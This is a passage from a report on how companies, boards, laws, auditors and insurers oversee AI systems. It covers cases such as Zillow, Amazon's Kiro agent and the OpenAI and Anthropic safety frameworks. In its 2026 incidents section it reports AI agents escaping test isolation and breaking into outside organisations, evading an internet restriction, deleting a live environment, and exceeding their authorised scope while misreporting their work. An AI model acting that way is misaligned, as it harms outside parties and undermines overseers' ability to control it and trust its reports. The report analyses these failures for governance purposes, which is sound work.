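The dispute applies less well to the other episodes. In the retail outage, a person acted on the AI tool's advice, so the agent's autonomy was not the issue, though tighter limits on what one team could affect would have helped. At Commonwealth Bank, neither tighter permissions nor more human approval of the bot's actions would have corrected the managers' forecast. Zillow reduced people's role in some of its offers, but if the shareholders are right, most of the harm came from people overruling the model, so keeping them in the process made things worse.

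Zillow most obviously needed a limit on how much money it could have at stake while its forecasts were outside the range it had set for itself. For example, it could have halved its monthly purchases after any quarter in which the average result missed that range in either direction. This rule would have slowed buying after the profitable second quarter of 2021, when purchases more than doubled. Executives trying to reach 5,000 homes a month would have hated the rule, so the board would probably have had to impose it.

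### Who stepped in

| Episode | What the system could do | Who brought the problem to light | Who stepped in | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2021 | Feed the price of offers; set some initial offers | Bloomberg, KeyBanc, then the company | The board | Zillow closed the business |
| Amazon's cloud, December 2025 | Change and delete a live environment | Employees, through the Financial Times | Amazon has not named anyone | Peer review for production access |
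| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Advise an engineer | Customers, then leaked documents | A senior vice-president's weekly meeting | New guidance; senior sign-off disputed |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Sort incoming calls | Call-centre staff and their union | The union, through the tribunal; the chief executive apologised | The bank reversed the job cuts |

Public reports show a board's involvement in only one of the four episodes. Zillow's directors voted on whether to keep an entire business, and the company had to report a loss of that size to investors. The other boards may have discussed their episodes privately. A board that only wants to know how much money the company lost also doesn't need to hear that an AWS cost-tracking tool was down for 13 hours, since AWS took in $35.6 billion in a single quarter.

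But a small loss can reveal a serious failure of control. The role that let Kiro delete the Cost Explorer environment could have belonged to an agent working on something much more important. Under the reporting triggers suggested earlier for the retailer's refund agent, the chair of the responsible committee would have received a call about Kiro the same day.

Most of the people who raised the alarm had no formal role in controlling the systems. Call-centre staff could see the queue that their managers had misjudged, and a senior AWS employee told a newspaper that the outages had been foreseeable. Some of them may have warned their managers first, but if so, the warnings did not have enough effect. A company that wants to learn of such problems before journalists do needs a way for staff to report them to someone above their managers.

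### What counts as an AI incident

The companies' own explanations are an unreliable basis for counting AI failures, because Zillow and Amazon each chose the less damaging explanation. Zillow blamed its forecasting, while its shareholders blame the managers. It was leaving the business that depended on the forecasts, and an unpredictable market is easier to defend in court than a hidden overlay. Amazon, which still wants customers to buy its agents, blamed its engineers, although the newspaper's sources blamed the way the company used its agent.

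A survey that asks executives whether an AI agent has ever caused an incident would have the same problem. Amazon would presumably answer no for December, and Commonwealth Bank could truthfully do the same. A survey that asked about any unexpected result from using AI would count all four episodes. To compare two surveys, a reader therefore needs to know the exact question each asked, who answered it and whether the sponsor sells software for controlling agents.

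The share of companies reporting an incident also depends on how many agents they run. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with 10 agents would have about a 1 percent chance of at least one incident. A company with 3,000 agents would have a 95 percent chance, even though each agent was no more likely to cause one. If most large companies report an incident, the reason could simply be that they run many agents. The number of incidents per thousand agents, or per million actions, would be a much better measure of whether control is improving, but a company can calculate it only if it knows how many agents it has.

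## How companies that build AI models govern their own systems

A company that buys an AI model can refuse to connect it to anything important. The developer must decide earlier whether to keep training the model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to sell it. It also has to run the model to find out what it can do, and several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during such tests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have unusually elaborate arrangements for stopping a model. Executives at both companies decide whether to do so, but people outside management can overrule them.

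### OpenAI's executives decide and its board can reverse them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards while the model is still in development. A decision goes through three stages:

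1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards for the model.
2. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
3. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. It can demand reports, and the board can reverse what the executives decided.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the executives can also decide without the advisory group. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

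The power to reverse a decision is a weaker check than a requirement to approve it first. Under OpenAI's framework, a release can go ahead unless the committee learns of a problem in time and objects. OpenAI can withdraw the model afterwards, but that won't undo any attack already carried out with it.

The people who check OpenAI's models have also moved closer to the people who build them. In July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. The safety department now answers to a vice-president for research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report by Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in the design of models. He is probably right, but the executive in charge of the safety staff now also has research goals to meet, a conflict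 that the three lines model tries to avoid. OpenAI kept a separate head of preparedness, who deals with the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. It set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the directors to that duty. The trust has five trustees, whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in its success, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted on a discussion forum that directors chosen by the trust became a majority in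 April 2026.

The trust can't block a model's release by itself. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and acts by electing and removing directors. If the trustees thought a release was too dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace the four directors they elect, who would then have to outvote the other three and order Amodei to stop it.

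The trustees would also have to learn of the danger before the release. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, helps with this. Under the 2025 version, according to Stelling and colleagues, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided on each release, and the trust received their decision and the reports behind it before the release went ahead. *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, published by the partisan news site Conservative Free Press, describes a similar arrangement in the current version, in which the two executives give final approval and the board and the trust receive reports.

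Anthropic's seven founders control the election of the other three directors. They jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can decide any ordinary shareholder proposal. The founders own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Their ordinary shares also carry some of the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes, so outside investors have less than that.

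Shareholders may be able to take away the trust's power. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a rule that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard against the trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger thezvi concludes from the October 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This could help the trustees in a dispute, because the employees with the most votes would be those who had given up the most money.

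OpenAI's history suggests that employees have power even without special voting rights. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's staff might make the same threat if a trust ordered the company to hold back a model, whatever the trust's legal rights.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL also reports that Anthropic used an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. In a 2026 announcement about the economist Ben Bernanke, Anthropic calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops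 and deploys AI". Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees and the committee depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain the dangers to them properly.

### Meta and Alphabet

Neither Meta nor Alphabet has a trust or foundation above its board. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, is also its chief executive, and his shares carry most of the votes. At the next election, he could vote out any director who tried to stop him from releasing a model. Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of the votes, but they employ someone else as chief executive and could overrule him. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes too, but they can't elect most of the board.

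This much control also lets a cautious founder hold a model back for a year without fearing a shareholder revolt. At Meta, however, outsiders have no vote that could make its founder more cautious, while Anthropic's trust has such a vote for as long as the trust exists.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Developers publish their rules for dangerous models in *safety frameworks*, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each one. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked all 780 scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

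Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between such a company and the median was widest in risk governance, where it would have scored 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Companies could therefore improve most in risk governance by copying each other, which would require no new research.

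| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10% | 18% | 90% | 0% |

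Of the twelve developers, only OpenAI and Naver scored well for having a board committee. Anthropic scored 25 percent because its board received reports, although it had no designated risk committee at the time. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI's committee can reverse a decision, but the framework gives it no internal auditors to check what the executives report, which is a weakness. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

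The scores measure companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. Amazon and Meta are large listed companies and almost certainly have internal auditors, so a zero means only that the framework gives those auditors no role in checking dangerous models. A company can also break a promise that earned it a good score. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised in its framework. The draft framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those limits on cyber tests in July 2025. The final framework, published the next month, left the limits out.

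SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous. Some results are already out of date because they cover Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 revision, and Anthropic has since created its safety and risk committee.

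### How internal audit could work at a developer

The low scores for internal audit raise the question of what an auditor could usefully do in a company that releases a new model every few months. Gomez and colleagues compare the options, starting with who should do the audits. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but may hesitate to criticise colleagues. An outside firm is more independent, but the developer has to let outsiders see how it protects its models. They see advantages in combining the two, with an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed.

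A developer could audit its models frequently and its decision procedures once a year, because findings about a model go out of date sooner than findings about who may approve a release. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would usually find about three new ones.

Auditors need meeting minutes and internal reports to check whether the right people approved a release. To check whether monitoring works, they need logs and access to the systems themselves, which makes a leak more harmful. Gomez and colleagues suggest limits such as a closed room for reading sensitive material or access that expires after a set time.

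The paper draws on auditing standards and earlier research and doesn't test any of these arrangements at a developer. It also acknowledges that founders used to moving quickly may not tolerate a truly independent auditor. But some of the work would take little effort. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor who doesn't know how to train a model could choose three past releases and check whether the advisory group had seen each one, what it had recommended, and when the board committee heard about it.

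### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI has one of the best board committees on paper, but the company did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible.

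Anthropic disclosed a similar failure at the end of July. Its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured. Some of those tests dated back to April, about three months before the public learned of the problem, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had put a model at that level. The rating means that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers two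 days later, with extra safeguards. This was consistent with its framework, which requires safeguards at the Critical level but doesn't require the company to keep the model off the market.

A second pause followed in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and visited government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume training its most advanced models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports a more recent trigger, an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and reported the incident within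 five days.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would hold back the newer GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain, the head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for accurately telling users what work it had done. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, but Jain described this as a trade-off with staying in scope. A company that deployed the model would have faced the same trade-off, since a more persistent agent is also more likely to look for a way around a limit.

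| Event | How the problem came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI identified its agents 7 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it | Up to about 3 months from the earliest tests |
| OpenAI's agent evades an internet restriction | OpenAI stopped the training run | OpenAI reported it within 5 days |
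| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its scope in tests | OpenAI's own testing | None: OpenAI found it before release |

OpenAI seems to have become quicker at noticing problems between July and September, though the evidence covers only two months and a handful of incidents. The GPT-6.1 decision is the best evidence that OpenAI's controls worked, because the company found the fault itself and customers never received the model.

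It is much less clear whether the board was involved in the decision. Neither CBS News nor Beaumont mentions the Safety and Security Committee, and Jain, who explained the decision, is an employee. The committee may have reviewed it privately. But a board committee can prove its independence only by refusing a model release that executives want, and no such refusal seems to have become public at either company. The pauses show that OpenAI's executives will stop work after an embarrassing incident, but not what would happen if the executives wanted to continue.

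The incidents also changed the directors' legal position. Anthropic is a Delaware company (cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so its board has a duty of oversight. Breaking into another organisation's computers may be illegal, so a repeat would carry legal as well as business risk, and the directors can no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of the danger. As at Boeing, a credible plan from managers would probably protect the directors.

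### Competition and the price of a pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down and accept outside evaluation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea of outside evaluation. Thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but will slow down only if they do too.

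Anthropic reasons that if it stops alone, the others will carry on and the world will be no safer. This is a serious argument, since a careful developer that falls far behind has little influence over its rivals. But the exception for competition applies under the industry's normal conditions. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck and neck. If both had Anthropic's rule, neither would have to pause, however dangerous its models had become, because neither would have a significant lead. Stelling and colleagues saw this problem in several frameworks that measure risk against what competitors have already released, and warned that standards could weaken everywhere at once.

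Anthropic's share sale adds to the pressure. The company began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, but they can sell, and the founders' wealth depends on the share price. Each founder holds around 243 million shares, including some options. At the offer price of $83, if delaying a model cut the share price by 10 percent, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. Many employees own shares too.

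The company could still afford to wait. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, and had to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months under its contracts for computing power and other supplies. With the money from the sale, it could pay those bills for a year with no revenue and have well over $100 billion left for wages and other costs. A pause in training also wouldn't cut off revenue from the models it already sells.

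Anthropic's long-term commitments are harder to reconcile with a pause. They total about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly, which requires better models. If a trustee asked for a six-month delay, the executives would all make this argument.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. The warning gives the directors some protection if they hold back a model and the share price falls. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, Fortune, 2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold after a missed revenue target. Anthropic hasn't missed one yet, and its revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third.

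OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra just before asking investors for money, and its willingness to disappoint customers at that point counts in its favour. The Paypers reports that in October the company was hurrying to secure investors before Anthropic's share sale, and that it may sell its own shares to the public as early as 2027. But withholding GPT-6 Astra itself would have been a much harder test than withholding an improvement to it. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and told investors that growth had sped up since the launch.

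### The White House accord and outside assessors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed the delay. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its provisions are much the same as the measures that Stelling and colleagues had found missing from most safety frameworks nine months earlier.

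Companies such as Meta and Google, whose frameworks scored 10 percent or less for a board risk committee, would have to change the most to meet the accord. Earlier in the year, Alphabet's shareholders overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to give its audit committee formal responsibility for AI. OpenAI already had a suitable committee. Anthropic's appeared in its October prospectus, but the accord may not be the reason, since companies preparing to sell shares often reorganise their boards.

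OpenAI has done the most publicly since then. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to the list of announcements on its *Safety* page. A week later it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment, meaning whether the models do what people intend. The procedures for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees, and when the assessors may publish.

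This is probably more useful than an ordinary audit for finding a model that exceeds its scope, because the assessors specialise in AI behaviour. It also begins to address a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in all twelve frameworks, none of which promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. But it is hard to attribute to the accord, since Altman had endorsed outside evaluation before he signed. Assessors who study models and safeguards may also never ask whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the Hugging Face attack in July, or how it responded. The accord's external auditor could ask both questions if the companies give it access to the board's records.

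## Outside checks: laws, auditors and insurers

Regulators, outside auditors and insurers can make managers disclose information they would not have volunteered to the board, but these outsiders also depend on what the company shows them. A regulator usually looks at an AI system only after a complaint or an incident. An auditor may spend a few weeks with the company's documents and staff. An insurer mainly sees an application form and, later, the claims.

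Four recent laws show what governments now ask of companies. None of the duties in the table had taken effect by late November 2026.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | From | Penalty or enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversee, monitor, keep logs, suspend if risky | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
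| California SB 947 | Employers | No firing or discipline by software alone | 1 July 2027 | Labor commissioner, attorney general, local prosecutors |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Mainly deployers | Notice, explanation, human review, records | 1 January 2027 | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

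### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to deployers in the EU, and to deployers elsewhere if their system's output is intended for use in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company that uses AI to screen applicants for jobs in Germany therefore has to comply.

Article 26 covers only "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside this group, and so would most coding agents, because the Act classifies systems mainly by what they are for and hardly at all by how much they can do unsupervised. The online lender's loan agent would fall inside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the lender would have to:

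- use the agent according to the provider's instructions;
- assign its oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do the job;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the agent, and if it has reason to think that the agent may be dangerous even when used as instructed, tell the provider and the regulator and suspend its use;
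- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that AI is involved in decisions about them.

An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them.

The duty to suspend probably changes a board's position most. Boeing's directors were safe in Delaware because managers kept bringing them plans to fix a recurring problem. But if the lender's monitoring suggested that the agent refuses women more often than men with the same finances, Article 26 would probably require the lender to stop using the agent while it worked on a plan. The directors would therefore need to know beforehand who can stop the agent and how the company would handle loans without it.

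The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is short. The lender's agent overcharged borrowers for six months, so a company that deleted its logs as early as the law allows would already be losing the records of the first loans. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these requirements. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

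Under the amended text of the EU AI Act published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the maximum fine for a large company that deploys AI is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, which is large enough to concern an audit committee even if it has no particular interest in AI.

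### Firing by software in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. As the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If it relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, the employer can't use it. (The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, but that seems to belong to a companion law on layoffs.)

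In the same article's example, software flags an employee for chronic absence. The reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer has to drop the matter. This is a better design than an ordinary approval gate because a reviewer under SB 947 has to find evidence that supports the software's finding, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when they only had to click.

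The law's weak point is that it doesn't define "primarily". An employer could claim that the software was only one factor among several and skip the corroboration. The fired employee may not be able to tell, because employers have to send a notice about the software only if they relied primarily on it. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* lists the officials who can enforce the law, but those officials will often depend on employees to complain.

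The companion law, SB 951, covers mass layoffs that AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes. From 2027, the layoff notice must name the type of technology and the job functions the company is automating, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Commonwealth Bank's managers might have checked their forecast for the voice bot more carefully if they had been required to publish a similar notice.

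### Colorado's shorter law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), anyone who deploys such software must tell the people affected beforehand. If the result is bad for them, the deployer must explain the decision and the software's role within 30 days. They can ask the deployer to correct wrong data, and they can seek a review by a trained person with the authority to override the software.

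Colorado's legislature dropped the parts of the 2024 law that would have involved boards most. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), these were a duty of care, a risk management programme and impact assessments. The legislature also removed the legal protection for companies that follow a recognised framework such as NIST's, which gave them a reason to adopt one. But the new law creates figures that a board could use. If 1,000 refused borrowers ask for a review and the lender reverses 150 refusals, the agent has a problem that its average accuracy might not reveal.

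If a lender failed to explain 500 refusals and each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. However, only the attorney general can sue, and the National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) mentions a conditional 60-day period in which a company can fix the problem.

Colorado is less certain to enforce the law from January. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April. The suit challenged the 2024 law, which no longer stands, so a deployer would be unwise to rely on the suspension. The attorney general has scheduled a 26 October hearing on detailed rules.

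### Yearly audits in Illinois

These laws set rules for how deployers must treat people but don't require outside checks. Illinois will require independent audits of developers under SB 315, signed on 6 July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this requirement takes the law a significant step further than those of California and New York. Unlike the White House accord, SB 315 is also enforceable in court.

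The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on its safety framework and public reports. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and handles the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power.

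The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have spent decades agreeing on such standards for company accounts, but auditors of AI safety have far fewer agreed standards to follow. The act also lets each developer set its own danger thresholds, and the auditor will mostly verify promises that the developer wrote itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. It is very hard to break a promise worded with phrases like "may consider", which lowered companies' scores in the SaferAI study.

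The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor might hope to be hired again the next year, and the audit provisions don't require the developer to change auditors periodically. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

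The largest developers will worry very little about fines. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A published report that a developer had ignored its own framework would probably hurt it more, especially if it had public shareholders.

The act's less noticed rules on internal safety reports could affect directors more than its audit requirement. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with directors at least once a quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't see it. Managers therefore can't keep an engineer's warning from the board the way managers at Teligent could, and a director who ignores a clear warning of illegal conduct could face a red-flag claim.

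The act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but it defines them narrowly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody has reported that the attack caused a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. It would therefore count only under the one remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack fits, so the state might never receive a report of a similar one.

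### Who may audit: SB 813 and AB 1405

California has focused more on the auditors. Its AB 1405 began as a proposal to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and to let the public report misconduct to that agency. ITPro now lists a registry of AI auditors among the state's laws. A board can use a registry to check who has enrolled and perhaps who has attracted complaints, but not to judge how good an auditor is at finding faults.

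SB 813, which Mills says California enacted in 2026, began a year earlier as a more ambitious plan under which the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. The enacted version may have dropped that defence. If the defence survived, it would give developers a much stronger reason to seek an audit than a $1 million fine would, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

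### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use software to screen candidates to have an outside auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish the results. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common warning level in American discrimination cases. The audit doesn't examine whether the software picks good employees.

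For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because the software was fair, or because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

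The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

This evidence bears more on whether employers publish audits than on how well auditors work. It still suggests that Illinois was right to use revenue and computing power to determine which developers need audits, because these criteria leave a developer less room to exempt itself. Illinois will also publish a list of registered developers, so outsiders can see whose audit is missing.

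### How insurance covers AI losses

Most companies never bought insurance for AI, but their existing policies covered some AI losses because insurers had not excluded them. Fenwick gives the examples of a cyber policy that covers a data breach involving an AI system and an *errors and omissions* policy (insurance for faulty professional or technical services) that covers a software failure. Insurers have begun to add explicit terms about AI, usually exclusions.

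The most important exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for much of the industry. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes forms, available from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The definition covers any trained system able to create "content or responses", which would include almost every AI agent built on a language model. The forms are optional, but Jones Day expects many insurers to adopt them, according to its *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026).

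These exclusion forms may matter less to a typical deployer than they seem to, because general liability insurance pays other people for injuries, damaged property and a few wrongs such as defamation. Even without the exclusion, it wouldn't cover the retailer's own loss if its agent paid out $2.5 million in mistaken refunds. Zillow's write-down and Amazon's outage were also the companies' own losses. The exclusion matters more to a company whose chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about a gas heater. Jones Day notes that cyber or property insurance may still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business.

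Some insurers sell policies made for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering one, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. To buy such a policy, a company must test its system properly before launch. The policy would not help much if the system was wrong from the start, as Air Canada's chatbot may have been.

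In principle, an insurer can put a price on a missing control. Suppose it covers the retailer's refund losses and expects a sudden six-hour failure once in ten years. With only the $500 ceiling, the failure costs $2.5 million, or an average of $250,000 a year. Adding the hourly stop reduces the loss to $100,000, or $10,000 a year. The insurer could then cut the premium by up to $240,000 a year and be no worse off, a saving far larger than the cost of building the stop.

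The insurer has to believe that the stop works. It can ask about this on the application form, and a company that answers falsely may lose its cover when it makes a claim. The insurer also has to guess how often agents fail, since companies rarely publish their failures. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so one bad update could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers normally rely on their customers' accidents being mostly unrelated, so an exclusion is understandable.

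### Directors' own cover

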